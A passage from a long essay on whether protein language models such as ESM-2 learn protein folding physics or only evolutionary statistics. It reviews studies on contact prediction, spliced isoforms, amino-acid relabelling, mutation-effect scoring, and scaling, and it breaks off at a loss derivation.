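Physicists would call the exponent, with its sign reversed, an energy. That name is misleading here because a Potts model of a protein family contains no atoms, distances or temperature. Bisardi, Rodriguez-Rivas and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Sequence-Space Exploration and Emergence of Epistatic Signals in Protein Evolution*, treat it as a stand-in for fitness, so a sequence with low energy is one that selection would probably keep. They also mention that researchers sampled new sequences from such a model for one enzyme family and got enzymes that worked in living cells. So a model can predict contacts and produce new working proteins without representing any folding physics.

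Two groups repeatedly mutated genes for antibiotic resistance, each time keeping the variants that still protected bacteria against a low dose. From the resulting correlations, one group could infer contacts accurately enough to build a structural model, while the other got only a weak signal. Bisardi and colleagues used simulations to explain the difference, and attributed it to how far the sequences had diverged and how many of them each group had read. The same physical forces acted in both experiments, but recovering the contacts depended on how much mutation and selection the sequences reflected.

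### Spliced proteins that keep their old shape

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) considered three hypotheses about what ESM-2 has learned. The physics hypothesis is that it has learned how protein chains fold. The family hypothesis is that it stores something like a Potts model for each protein family, identifies which family a sequence belongs to, and retrieves that family's contacts. The motif hypothesis is that it stores much smaller models that different families can share, each for a pair of short fragments that tend to touch.

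One test of the physics hypothesis used proteins shortened by alternative splicing. Before a cell translates a gene's message into a protein, it often leaves out some segments of the message, so one gene can produce several versions of a protein, called isoforms. In some isoforms the missing segment comes from the middle of a unit that normally folds as a whole, and what remains probably cannot fold in the usual way. The spliced sequence is still almost identical to the full-length one over most of its length, so a method that relies on resemblance will tend to predict the old structure. A method that computes forces should give a different result, because part of the structure is gone.

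Zhang and colleagues collected 18 such isoforms from earlier studies and ran them through AlphaFold 2, which takes an alignment as input, and through OmegaFold and ESMFold, which use protein language models. All three generally predicted, with fairly high confidence, that the remaining chain would keep the shape it has in the full-length protein.

Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is the clearest example. It is mostly helices packed against each other, and one recorded human isoform lacks the first two, A and B. The predicted structures of this isoform differ from the matching part of normal myoglobin by an average of 0.49 ångströms for AlphaFold 2, 0.81 for ESMFold and 1.01 for OmegaFold, all about the size of an atom or less. But helices A and B normally cover several water-repelling amino acids, which line an open cleft in the predicted isoform. A real chain would be unlikely to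 stay like that in water, because such exposed patches tend to stick to one another or to other proteins. Zhang and colleagues scored how prone each surface was to such sticking, and the score rose for many of the isoforms.

Nobody had measured the structures of these isoforms, so the test relies on a physical argument that the predictions are wrong. The argument is convincing for myoglobin. It is less clear how much of the error comes from ESM-2. ESMFold's folding network was trained on measured structures, which come overwhelmingly from proteins that do fold, and that alone might bias it towards predicting a folded structure. AlphaFold 2 makes the same mistake without using a protein language model.

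### Reading pair terms out of a network

To examine ESM-2 without any part trained on structures, Zhang and colleagues devised the categorical Jacobian. It measures how changing one amino acid affects the network's predictions everywhere else. For a protein of length L, the steps are:

1. Run the sequence through the network and record its logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities, for all twenty amino acids at every position.
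2. Put each of the twenty amino acids in turn at position 1 and rerun the network each time. Do the same for every other position.
3. Subtract the original scores from the new ones. The entry J[i,a,j,b] is the change in the score for amino acid b at position j when a goes in at position i.
4. Centre the entries around zero, and average the effect of i on j with the effect of j on i.
5. Reduce the 400 numbers for each pair of positions to one, by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
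6. Apply the row and column correction that Rao and colleagues used on attention maps.

The result is an L-by-L table, and the highest entries are the predicted contacts. A protein of 300 amino acids requires about 6,000 runs.

When applied to a Potts model, the procedure returns the pair terms themselves. In a Potts model, the score for amino acid b at position j is hⱼ(b) plus one pair term for each other position. Changing position i from its present amino acid xᵢ to a changes only one of those terms, so the score changes by Jᵢⱼ(a,b) − Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ,b). Centring removes the second part, which doesn't depend on a. Researchers can therefore use the procedure to compare ESM-2, which has billions of parameters, directly with a simple model of one family.

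Zhang and colleagues did this for 1,431 proteins, taking the L/2 highest-ranked long-range pairs for each. On average, about 67% of the pairs were correct when ranked by a linear model fitted to each family's alignment. The figure was about 80% for the categorical Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and about 87% for a contact predictor that was trained on structures and used ESM-2's attention as input. (These figures are not comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, who took twice as many pairs.) So most of the contact information can be extracted from the network's own predictions, without structural labels.

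The pair terms from ESM-2 also resembled those from the linear models, and the resemblance increased with network size until it levelled off at around 150 million parameters. One advantage of ESM-2 over the linear models was that it gave values for amino acid combinations that never occur in a family's alignment.

We would expect this if ESM-2 had learned coevolution from thousands of families. But it doesn't by itself refute the physics hypothesis, because a network that simulated folding would also respond most strongly at the positions that touch the changed one. The choice of proteins also matters, because Zhang and colleagues included only families with more than 1,000 known sequences, for which evolutionary statistics are plentiful.

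### How much of the protein the network needs

The family and motif hypotheses predict different results when most of a sequence is hidden. If ESM-2 has to recognise the whole family, visible amino acids anywhere in the protein should help it about equally. If it looks up pairs of motifs, the amino acids next to the two touching segments should help much more than the same number scattered elsewhere.

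Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein's sequence except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein. They then revealed more of the sequence, either outwards from the segments or at random positions, and checked when the contacts reappeared in the predicted map. When the segments were close together in the chain, contacts reappeared for half of the pairs once about 16 neighbouring amino acids were visible on each side. For pairs more than 100 positions apart, this took about 30. Revealing neighbours was two and a half to three times as effective as revealing random positions.

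The contacts often came back all at once. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, two helices touch although their centres are at positions 225 and 421 in the sequence. ESM-2 predicted no contact between them with 13 neighbouring amino acids visible on each side, but predicted the contact in full with 14. Among the pairs that recovered at all, 64% to 82%, depending on their distance apart, gained more than half of the full score from a single additional amino acid.

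A sudden change like this looks more like recognising a pattern that has become long enough to identify than like calculating forces, because revealing a fourteenth neighbour does not change the forces between two helices. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 estimates the probability of a contact from the two stretches of sequence around it, and that the length of sequence it needs depends on the motif.

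They also estimated how much storage this would take. Storing values for all 400 amino-acid combinations at every pair of positions, across about 20,000 known families with an average length of 256, would take 261 billion numbers. Keeping only about four contacts per position reduces this to 4 billion, close to the 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 stopped improving much. The match may be a coincidence, since ESM-2 may have levelled off for lack of sequences instead.

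Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a long enough visible stretch might let ESM-2 recognise the whole protein. Consistent with this, Nainani and colleagues found that ESM-2 recognised domains on the way to predicting contacts in the two proteins they examined. To check individual links between features, they set an early feature to the value it had when prediction failed, recorded how a later feature responded, and then changed only the later feature in a fresh run. In MetXA, several features for short patterns fed into one that responds to the enzyme's own type of domain.

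This evidence favours a mixture of the family and motif hypotheses. The network starts from short motifs but also represents the larger units they belong to. Nainani and colleagues stress that they traced dependencies inside the network and make no claim about biochemical mechanism. The post *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* is less careful. It reports a feature in ESM-2 that detects a three-letter pattern, HRD, at the working site of enzymes called kinases, and presents such findings as evidence that the network had learned "complex biochemistry". But as with the nucleophilic elbow, a feature can respond to the letters at such a site without representing the reaction.

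Some of ESM-2's predictions depend even less on the input sequence. Cells begin almost every protein with the amino acid methionine and often cut it off afterwards. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how the smallest version of ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, predicts this first methionine. When they hid the first amino acid of 500 proteins whose database entries begin with a different one, the model predicted methionine for most of them. They also tested a varied set of 63 sequences, including shuffled proteins and random strings, and methionine was the top prediction for 57. The other six each consisted of a single repeated amino acid.

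The network adds a roughly constant preference for methionine at the first position, which other evidence can outweigh. When a run of alanines followed the hidden position, the score for methionine hardly changed as the run grew longer, while the score for alanine rose and overtook it after nine or ten alanines. Jedryszek and Crook also isolated the parts of the network responsible for the preference. On their own, those parts predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside the protein, while the full network never predicted it there.

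When a network lacks better information, methionine is the right guess, and an 8-million-parameter network may rely on such defaults more than a large one does. The study isn't about folding, but it shows that a confident and usually correct prediction can come from a stored average, with no sign of the biological process that produces the average.

### Why relatives should not matter to physics

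How a protein folds doesn't depend on how many of its relatives biologists have sequenced. If ESM-2 computed the effect of forces on a chain, it should do about as well on a protein with three known relatives as on one with three thousand, provided the two are equally hard to fold. But its accuracy rises strongly with the number of similar sequences in its training data, at every network size. Zhang and colleagues considered this enough to contradict the physics hypothesis even before they looked at isoforms.

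ESM-2's poorer predictions for proteins with few known relatives count heavily against the idea that it has learned general laws of folding. They are weaker evidence against a rough and partial physics, because anything a network learns from examples tends to work best on similar cases. These proteins may also be unusual in other ways that make them hard to predict.

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, estimated the effect of familiarity. On 200 of the proteins that Zhang and colleagues had used, the categorical Jacobian of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 was right about 73% of its top pairs, by a stricter definition of contact. Thorstenson then tested proteins whose structures became public after ESM-2's training data were collected, excluding any with a close match in a large sequence database. On the remaining 29, precision was 30 to 36 percentage points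 lower, both for the Jacobian and for a simple average of the best attention heads. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, since the newer proteins may also be harder to predict.

That still leaves a precision of around 40%, far better than guessing. It may not come from learned physics, because the filter removed only proteins that matched a known sequence at half or more of their positions. Members of a natural family typically differ at 70–80% of positions, according to Bisardi and colleagues, so a protein could pass the filter with most of its family still in the training data.

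Thorstenson also tried two networks from the ProGen2 series, which are trained to predict the next symbol, as GPT models are. Both methods of reading out contacts failed on them, which makes it harder to argue from ESM-2 to GPT. But the failures may be due more to the readout methods than to what the networks learned, and Thorstenson cautions that these networks differ from the others in several ways besides the training objective.

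### Renaming the amino acids

In November 2026, Batra and Keluskar questioned the evolutionary explanation in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*. They reasoned that if a network predicts contacts from coevolution alone, it shouldn't matter which letter stands for which amino acid.

They chose a one-to-one exchange among the twenty amino-acid letters and applied it to every position of every sequence in a family. Every K might become W, for instance, and every D might become L. They left gaps in the alignment as they were and did not retrain the networks. In the table of charges above, such an exchange would change the headings but not the counts of 450 and 50. A Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment therefore has the same pair terms under new names, J′ᵢⱼ(π(a), π(b)) = Jᵢⱼ(a,b), where π(a) is the new letter for a, and its predicted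 contacts don't change. Batra and Keluskar proved this for two standard ways of fitting such models, provided the fitting procedure treats all amino acids alike.

They then measured the share of each model's original top contacts that it still predicted after the renaming. Besides ESM-2, they tested AMPLIFY, a protein language model with its own training data, and MSA Transformer, which reads a whole alignment at once.

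| Share of original contacts kept | Letters exchanged at random | Letters exchanged only within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| Potts model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Random renaming reduced ESM-2 to roughly the level of chance. The number of changed letters can't fully explain this. In the protein cytochrome c, exchanges within groups of similar amino acids altered 76 of 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept 70% of the protein's contacts. When Batra and Keluskar put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, it kept about 1%. Larger versions of ESM-2 did better with exchanges between similar amino acids but no better with random ones. The results varied between proteins, and for protein G, a small domain, even a full set of exchanges within groups left only 7% of the contacts.

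The failure rules out the hypothesis that these networks compute contacts purely from patterns of covariation and treat the letters as interchangeable labels, as a Potts model does. It does not rule out the motif hypothesis, because a network that finds stored statistics by recognising short stretches of sequence would also fail when the letters change. ESM-2 receives only one sequence at a time, so it has no alignment columns from which to compute covariation afresh, and it could retrieve stored statistics only by recognising parts of that sequence.

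The failure also isn't evidence against the models having learned physics. Replacing every lysine with tryptophan produces a different molecule, which would probably not fold into the original shape. Even a perfect simulator of molecular forces would fail this test.

The milder exchanges are equally ambiguous. If a network's prediction changes little when lysine replaces arginine or the reverse, the network may have learned some chemistry, since both are positively charged, or only evolutionary statistics, since evolution also swaps them often. Batra and Keluskar took their groups from a standard table of substitutions between related proteins, so the groups themselves come from the evolutionary record.

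They note that a network trained on renamed sequences might pass. It very probably would, because the letters mean nothing to a network before training. The same training on a consistently renamed database should therefore produce the same network with its labels swapped. Anything ESM-2 has learned about the chemistry of lysine comes from where the letter K appears in its training sequences.

### The case for something deeper than lookup

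ESM-2 does seem to have inferred some chemistry. *AI for Biologists* points out that protein language models group amino acids internally by charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being told either property. In the renaming experiment, one set of swaps between amino acids in the same group changed 64 of the 76 positions in ubiquitin, a protein found in almost all complex cells. The resulting sequence occurs nowhere in nature and is further from the original than most natural relatives would be, yet ESM-2 kept most of the protein's contact map. A network that had only memorised strings of letters could not do that, so ESM-2 must have learned patterns in terms of kinds of amino acid.

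Newly designed proteins are the other main evidence for generalisation. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reported that ESM3, an earlier model from several of the same researchers as ESMC, can generate working proteins far from any known ones. Like Biohub's later binders, these proteins rule out simple copying, but they are weaker evidence that the model learned physics. ESM3, like ESMFold2, learned from protein structures as well as sequences. Researchers had already sampled working enzymes from a Potts model, so a purely statistical model can produce working proteins, at least within one family. A network that has learned many motifs and which of them fit together could combine them in ways that never evolved, without having learned the physics of folding.

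Biohub rejects the choice between physics and evolution, since its "core scientific hypothesis" is that a network trained on enough sequences will internalise the rules by which proteins fold. Sequences surely carry information about those rules, but the network may not represent them. A Potts model also captures the effects of physical rules on a protein family without representing the rules. ESMC's improvement over ESM-2 would be expected whether the networks learn the rules or only evolutionary statistics, because more sequences would supply more evidence about the rules and better statistics.

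The isoforms would be a better test. It would be good evidence of learned physics if ESMC's predictions for the shortened myoglobin changed as the exposed cleft requires, or if its accuracy no longer depended on how many relatives a protein has. For now, even a clean comparison on new proteins is difficult, because ESMC trained on more recent data and may have seen the proteins that Thorstenson used to test ESM-2.

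### Selection, folds and forces

These networks recover the fold more clearly than any other cause behind a protein sequence. ESM-2 infers which parts of a chain touch, even for sequences that look quite different from each other. The fold is a hidden variable, since it never appears in the training data but causes correlations there. However, what ESM-2 has learned about the fold is tied to recognisable pieces of sequence, which may be why ESMFold still predicts the usual fold for an isoform that has lost part of what held it together.

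Selection is less distinct in what the networks learn. They learn which sequences tend to survive, but the way mutation works also shapes those sequences. A single change in the DNA can turn a given amino acid into only some of the others. When Bisardi and colleagues ignored this in their simulations, the correlation between simulated and observed amino-acid frequencies fell from 0.86 to 0.65. Training a network to predict sequences does not push it to separate selection from mutation, because prediction depends only on their combined effect.

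These models show little sign of having learned the forces that fold proteins. A model of those forces would have to predict what happens when the temperature rises, when the surrounding liquid changes, or when two helices are missing. Sequence databases record almost nothing about temperature or the surrounding liquid, and the predictors that Zhang and colleagues tested were wrong about the missing helices. Zhang and colleagues also found that ESM-2 is inaccurate for proteins with more than one stable shape, where the balance of forces decides which shape the chain takes. Proteins therefore support the claim that prediction can uncover a hidden cause, but that cause is the shape that selection preserved, not the physics that produces it.

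## Does better prediction of biological sequences bring better knowledge of biology?

Biologists often want to know what a mutation will do, for example whether it will disable an enzyme or cause a disease. Researchers use protein language models to predict this. If a model has learned which sequences selection preserves, a mutation that makes a protein much less probable under the model is likely to be one that selection removes. Laboratories can measure the effects of mutations, so these predictions also test what the model has learned without a probe. For years, models that predicted sequences better also tended to predict the effects of mutations better, but this is no longer true for the largest models.

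### How researchers score a mutation

With ESM-2 and other networks trained by masked prediction, researchers hide one position and compare the probabilities of two amino acids there:

score = ln p(mutant | rest of the sequence) − ln p(original | rest of the sequence)

Suppose the original amino acid is lysine, and the network gives lysine a probability of 0.60, arginine 0.15 and tryptophan 0.003. Changing lysine to arginine then scores ln(0.15/0.60) = −1.39, and changing it to tryptophan scores ln(0.003/0.60) = −5.30. The network therefore ranks the second mutation as much more harmful, although its training included no data on the effects of mutations. Next-symbol models predict each position from the symbols on only one side of it, so researchers usually score a mutation with these models by comparing the probability of the whole mutated sequence with that of the whole original.

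Researchers check the scores against deep mutational scans. In these experiments, a laboratory makes thousands of variants of one protein and measures how well each one works, for instance by how fast yeast cells that depend on the protein grow. The usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the variants in the same order as the experiment did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark, has 217 such experiments on substitutions. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) reports that ESM-2 with 650 million parameters has an average rank correlation of 0.414 on them.

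That is useful but not impressive. A much simpler method only counts how often each amino acid appears in each column of a family's alignment. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method averaged about 0.36 on 154 of the experiments.

Carlin thinks people read too much into ProteinGym's single average, because it mixes growth rates, binding strengths and reaction speeds. In some of the experiments, engineers were adapting a protein to a new function, and the model receives no information about the molecule the protein is supposed to act on. No model could do well on those experiments from the sequence alone. But this objection is weaker when researchers compare networks of different sizes on the same experiments.

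### Ancestry can look like function

The scoring method treats log probability as an estimate of fitness, which in this literature means how well a protein does whatever selection rewards. Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (2022), examined when that is justified. In standard models of evolution, a lineage that mutates under constant selection for long enough ends up at sequence x with probability

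p∞(x) = (1/Z) exp(β f(x))

where f(x) is the logarithm of fitness, β is a positive constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the sequences in a database were independent samples from p∞, a better estimate of their distribution would also be a better estimate of fitness. But real sequences have common ancestors, often too recent for evolution to have erased the resemblance. They follow some other distribution, which the researchers call p₀.

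One of their examples involves two harmless mutations at different positions, where the second happens in a lineage that already has the first. No living organism then has the second mutation alone. With some invented numbers, the family might look like this:

| Mutations present | Share of the family (p₀) | Model that treats positions separately | Distribution if fitness alone mattered (p∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
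| Neither | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| First only | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

A perfect predictor of this family gives the last row a probability of zero, so it scores a harmless mutation as fatal. The simple model uses only the frequencies of the two mutations, a half for the first and a quarter for the second, and treats them as independent. It predicts the family worse than the perfect predictor, by 0.31 bits per sequence, but reflects fitness more accurately. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p∞, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.50 bits for the family's real distribution, which the perfect predictor matches.

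The simple model does well here because it correctly assumes that the two mutations don't affect each other. That assumption would be wrong for the pair of touching charges described earlier. Weinstein and colleagues proved a more general version for a broad class of models that includes Potts models. If a class of models can come close enough to p∞ but can't match p₀, the best fit to the data will be nearer to p∞ than the data are. They describe a "sweet spot" of complexity, where a model is flexible enough to represent fitness but not flexible enough to also represent the accidents of ancestry.

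Collecting more sequences doesn't separate the effects of fitness from those of shared ancestry. Suppose the order in which biologists list the sequences carries no information, which is reasonable for species that are all alive today. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an unlimited supply of such sequences looks exactly like independent draws from a single distribution. One can then invent a fitness function that would produce that distribution without shared ancestry, and it fits the data as well as the true combination of fitness and family tree. If two sequences resemble each other and differ from a third, they may be close relatives, or they may share a design that works especially well. Biologists need experiments or further assumptions, beyond the sequences themselves, to tell which.

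This problem could still be minor in practice, so Weinstein and colleagues tested it on real families. Because they could not observe p₀ directly, they fitted a very flexible statistical model that approaches any distribution as data accumulate and gives an uncertainty range for its estimate. They tested whether ordinary models predicted laboratory results better than p₀ would, anywhere in that range. The model that treats positions separately did so in 35 of 37 experiments, as did EVE, a neural network fitted to one family's alignment. A third model did so in 36.

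The results for disease were less one-sided. In predicting which human mutations cause disease in 97 genes, the simple model beat p₀ in 31 genes and lost in 5, while EVE beat p₀ in 46 and lost in 4. The remaining genes were undecided, perhaps because there were only a handful of known mutations per gene.

Each of these models learned from a single family. Weinstein and colleagues saw no reason why networks trained on many families would avoid the problem, and they cited early evidence from the ProGen2 series, in which the largest networks predicted sequences better but fitness worse.

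### Which proteins reach the database

Public protein databases grew without a plan to sample evolution evenly, as Arcadia Science (2024) points out. Biologists have sequenced humans, mice and the gut bacterium *E. coli* far more thoroughly than most other organisms. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (2024), Ding and Steinhardt found that these models systematically give higher probabilities to proteins from certain species, regardless of the protein. They traced much of this bias to how often each species appears in the databases. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species explains between 26% and 69% of the variation in log probability among proteins of the same type, depending on the model.

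The number of laboratories that study mice has no effect on how well a mouse enzyme works. Valence Labs notes that the bias toward well-studied species may do little harm to someone designing a protein for use in mice. It matters more to someone looking for the unusual adaptations of organisms that live in extreme conditions, because searching for more probable sequences may lead away from those adaptations.

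Viruses are another poorly sampled group. *Beyond Nativeness*, a 2026 study of the ESM networks, found that the networks' activations place proteins along a line from well-predicted cellular proteins, through viral proteins, to shuffled and random sequences. Viral proteins are functional, so their position on this line reflects how well the networks predict them, which depends at least partly on how often they appear in the training data.

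A protein can also get a high probability for reasons that have little to do with its relatives. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta found that many of the natural protein domains ESM-2 predicts most confidently contain repeats (*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, 2025). They then attached a second copy to the end of each of 1,000 domains. ESM-2's perplexity fell to about 1, its lowest possible value, meaning that the model gave each hidden amino acid a probability close to 1. The same thing happened when they doubled random strings of amino acids, which almost certainly don't make working proteins.

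The network was copying the matching amino acid from elsewhere in the sequence. In one domain, ESM-2 predicted only that a hidden amino acid, actually tryptophan, would be large and water-repelling. With a second copy of the domain attached, it predicted tryptophan with certainty. When the researchers changed the matching amino acid in the second copy to lysine, which is charged and a poor fit, it predicted lysine with equal certainty. Hiding the matching position brought the uncertainty back, while hiding a different position did not.

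Copying is a good way to predict real proteins because many contain repeats, but a high probability that comes from copying is not evidence that the protein works. The effect also depends on the network's design. CARP combines information from nearby positions and has no attention, and its predictions became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. The predictions of a third kind of network never became certain, even with 32 copies of a very short unit.

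Chance also affects the probability a model assigns to a protein. Hou and colleagues compared five copies of ESM-1v, an earlier network, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For about one protein in ten, the average log probability differed by more than 0.5 between copies, even though the protein's fitness was the same. The largest gap was for a mouse protein called Mafg. One copy gave its amino acids a typical probability of 0.33, and another gave them 0.10.

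### Why larger networks can do worse

In 2025 Pascal Notin, one of ProteinGym's creators, asked whether protein language models had stopped improving with scale. In several series of models, accuracy on the benchmark levelled off at around 1 billion parameters and declined beyond about 5 billion. The best methods combined alignments with protein structures, and even simple combinations of the two outperformed models with billions of parameters that used only sequences.

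Newer results fit that pattern. Hou and colleagues report that the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters outperforms the versions with 3 billion and 15 billion. In the ProGen3 series, the networks with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters outperform those with 10 billion and 46 billion. Eris trained a next-symbol network with 309 million parameters that averages 0.390 on ProteinGym, while the largest ProGen2, with 6.4 billion, averages 0.391.

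A larger network can be worse at predicting which mutations are harmful, as happened with PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours. In laboratory tests, about 20% of mutations in PTEN are harmful. The smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, is poor at predicting which amino acid belongs at each position, so it scores nearly every mutation close to zero. The largest gives nearly every original amino acid a probability close to 1, which leaves little for the alternatives, so almost every mutation looks harmful. Both networks had rank correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. A version with 150 million parameters gave high probabilities to the original amino acids at some positions but not others, and its correlation with measured effects on growth was 0.55.

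Like the largest ESM-2, a network that had memorised PTEN would predict the protein's sequence very well, but it would be as confident at positions where a change is harmless as at positions where a change is fatal. Hou and colleagues think current networks memorise some proteins and generalise about others, though nobody knows what determines which.

Across all 154 experiments, accuracy was highest when the network gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and fell when that probability was higher or lower. Near that value, ESM-2 networks of every size did about equally well. This helps explain the earlier finding in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* that unusually high or low probabilities go with poor predictions. It also explains why larger networks still make better predictions for viral proteins, which start out with such low probabilities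 that an increase helps.

Hou and colleagues disagree in part with Weinstein and colleagues about why large networks do worse. If the only reason were that the networks estimated the distribution of sequences too well, their probabilities should resemble those of models fitted directly to each family. For whole proteins, the probabilities from masked networks show little or no such resemblance. Some of the decline therefore seems to come from the networks' misplaced confidence rather than from an excellent estimate of p₀. On either account, training can lower the loss while the mutation scores get worse.

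More data has a similarly uneven effect. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* (2025) trained networks on yearly snapshots of a large protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, with no sign of levelling off, but some years' additions made them worse.

None of this happened with structure. Contact precision in ESMC kept rising with scale, as described earlier, and probes fitted to labelled data also tend to do better on larger networks. Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, fitted simple probes to every layer of 13 networks for 15 tasks. These are some of their results for the best layer of each ESM-2 network:

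| Parameters | Type of fold | Helix, strand or neither | Stability of variants | Species of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.708 |
| 150 million | 0.825 | 0.746 | 0.813 | 0.769 |
| 650 million | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.795 |
| 3 billion | 0.854 | not tested | 0.859 | 0.798 |

The stability column gives correlations with measured stability, and the others give a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Larger networks give the probes more activations at each position, which probably explains some of the improvement. But the larger networks evidently still contain information about what mutations do. The probe can find it because it is trained on labelled examples, whereas the mutation score uses only the network's final probabilities. Those probabilities come from the last layer, which was the best layer for a linear probe in only about 21% of the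 cases that Joeres and colleagues examined.

When Li, Amini and colleagues set up 370 experiments on this kind of reuse for *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), they noted that researchers understood little about how the features learned in prediction training relate to later tasks. Laboratory data seem to make a large difference. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar et al. (2025) found that larger ProGen3 networks gained more than smaller ones from further training on laboratory measurements. The larger networks also generated viable proteins from a wider range of families. So large networks contain at least as much knowledge of biology as small ones, but it is harder to get from the probability of a sequence.

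### Genomes, RNA and single cells

Genome models have the same difficulty, with more sources of variation. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter of DNA in genomes from across the tree of life. Both Evo 2 and its predecessor rank near the bottom of ProteinGym, and Notin took this as evidence that the extra information in DNA had not helped.

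Part of the reason may be that most amino acids can be encoded by several codons, or three-letter DNA sequences. Leucine has six, and species differ in which they use most. A network lowers its loss by learning these differences, although swapping one codon for another that encodes the same amino acid doesn't change the protein. A DNA model can also learn ancestry. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) report in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* that Pearce and colleagues (2025) found the relationships between species reflected in such a model's activations. ProteinGym is a narrow test of Evo 2, though, because much of a genome doesn't encode proteins and Evo 2's developers wanted the model to cover that part too.

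RNA, which carries copies of genes and does many other jobs in the cell, also folds, mainly by pairing its letters (A with U, and G with C). Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, adapted the categorical Jacobian to RNA. Because RNA has only four letters, the changes in a network's predictions were too noisy, so they measured how much each mutation changed the network's activations at every other position. They concluded that current RNA models have far too many parameters for the limited variety of known RNA sequences.

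Teng and colleagues also examined RhoFold+, which predicts RNA structures from the activations of a language model called RNA-FM. One test case was TAR, a short piece of RNA from HIV. A search for related sequences found only 19, all exact fragments of TAR, so there was no coevolution to learn from. They found no sign of coevolution in RNA-FM. RhoFold+ still predicted the right structure, which it had probably memorised, since TAR appears many times in the database of measured structures.

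The other case was a piece of messenger RNA rich in A and U, with no known relatives and no measured structure in the database. RhoFold+ predicted a straight chain with no pairing, although A and U pair readily and earlier laboratory work indicates that this RNA folds. Teng and colleagues chose the two examples deliberately and don't claim that such models always memorise. The memorisation in the TAR case was in the folding network, which was trained on structures, and not in the language model. ESMFold2's success may likewise come from its folding network rather than from ESMC.

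Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each of thousands of genes is in individual cells, not from molecular sequences. They typically learn to fill in hidden values. Some sort the genes by activity and treat the resulting list of names as a sentence. These models do learn real biology. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues traced which genes a model used to identify a cell's type, established marker genes ranked well above chance.

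Biologists would also like to use these models to predict what happens when they switch a gene on or off. Benchmarks by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025), among others, suggest that the models don't consistently beat much simpler methods at this. We have good reason to expect difficulty, because data on undisturbed cells show which genes are active together but not which gene controls which. Suppose that gene C activates both A and B. The activity of A is then an excellent guide to the activity of B, and a network trained to fill in hidden values will learn to use it, but switching off A does nothing to B. Kendiukhov (2026) looked for gene regulation in the models' attention weights, where the same ambiguity arises.

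Nobody knows the full set of controls in a real cell, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated much simpler cells, with 128 genes and rules they chose themselves. They trained a model on 8 million undisturbed cells, attached a second network, and continued training with a million cells that each had one gene altered. The combined system got the direction of the main responses largely right, with a correlation of 0.70. But even with this training, its average error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a method that ignores which gene was altered and always predicts the average altered cell.

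### The laboratory is part of the process

*AI for Biologists* emphasises that biological data are indirect measurements. They contain only what current instruments can detect and what researchers have chosen to study. These limits and choices are part of the data-generating process, meaning everything that causes the data to be as they are, and the prediction objective does not favour the parts that interest biologists. If laboratories sequence mice more often than moles, a network lowers its loss by learning what mouse proteins look like, just as it does by learning which amino acids are in contact in a folded protein. A good predictor of a protein database has therefore learned some mixture of function, ancestry, mutation and biologists' habits, but we can't determine the proportions from its loss.

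Besides the tasks in the table, Joeres and colleagues predicted the temperature at which proteins lose their shape, and their probe on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 reached a correlation of 0.79. Another probe identified which species the proteins came from, with a score of 0.80. Joeres and colleagues note that the two tasks are closely related. Organisms that live in hot places need heat-resistant proteins, so the first probe may have succeeded partly by recognising the species.

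## When must a good predictor recover the process behind its data?

Nobody knows the full process that produced the protein databases, so it is hard to say how much of it a network has recovered. Part of the answer follows mathematically from the definition of log loss. To study the rest, researchers can train networks on artificial data from a process they built, then look for that process inside the network.

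### What the loss determines

Suppose that p(x) is the true probability that symbol x comes next in some context, and q(x) is the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

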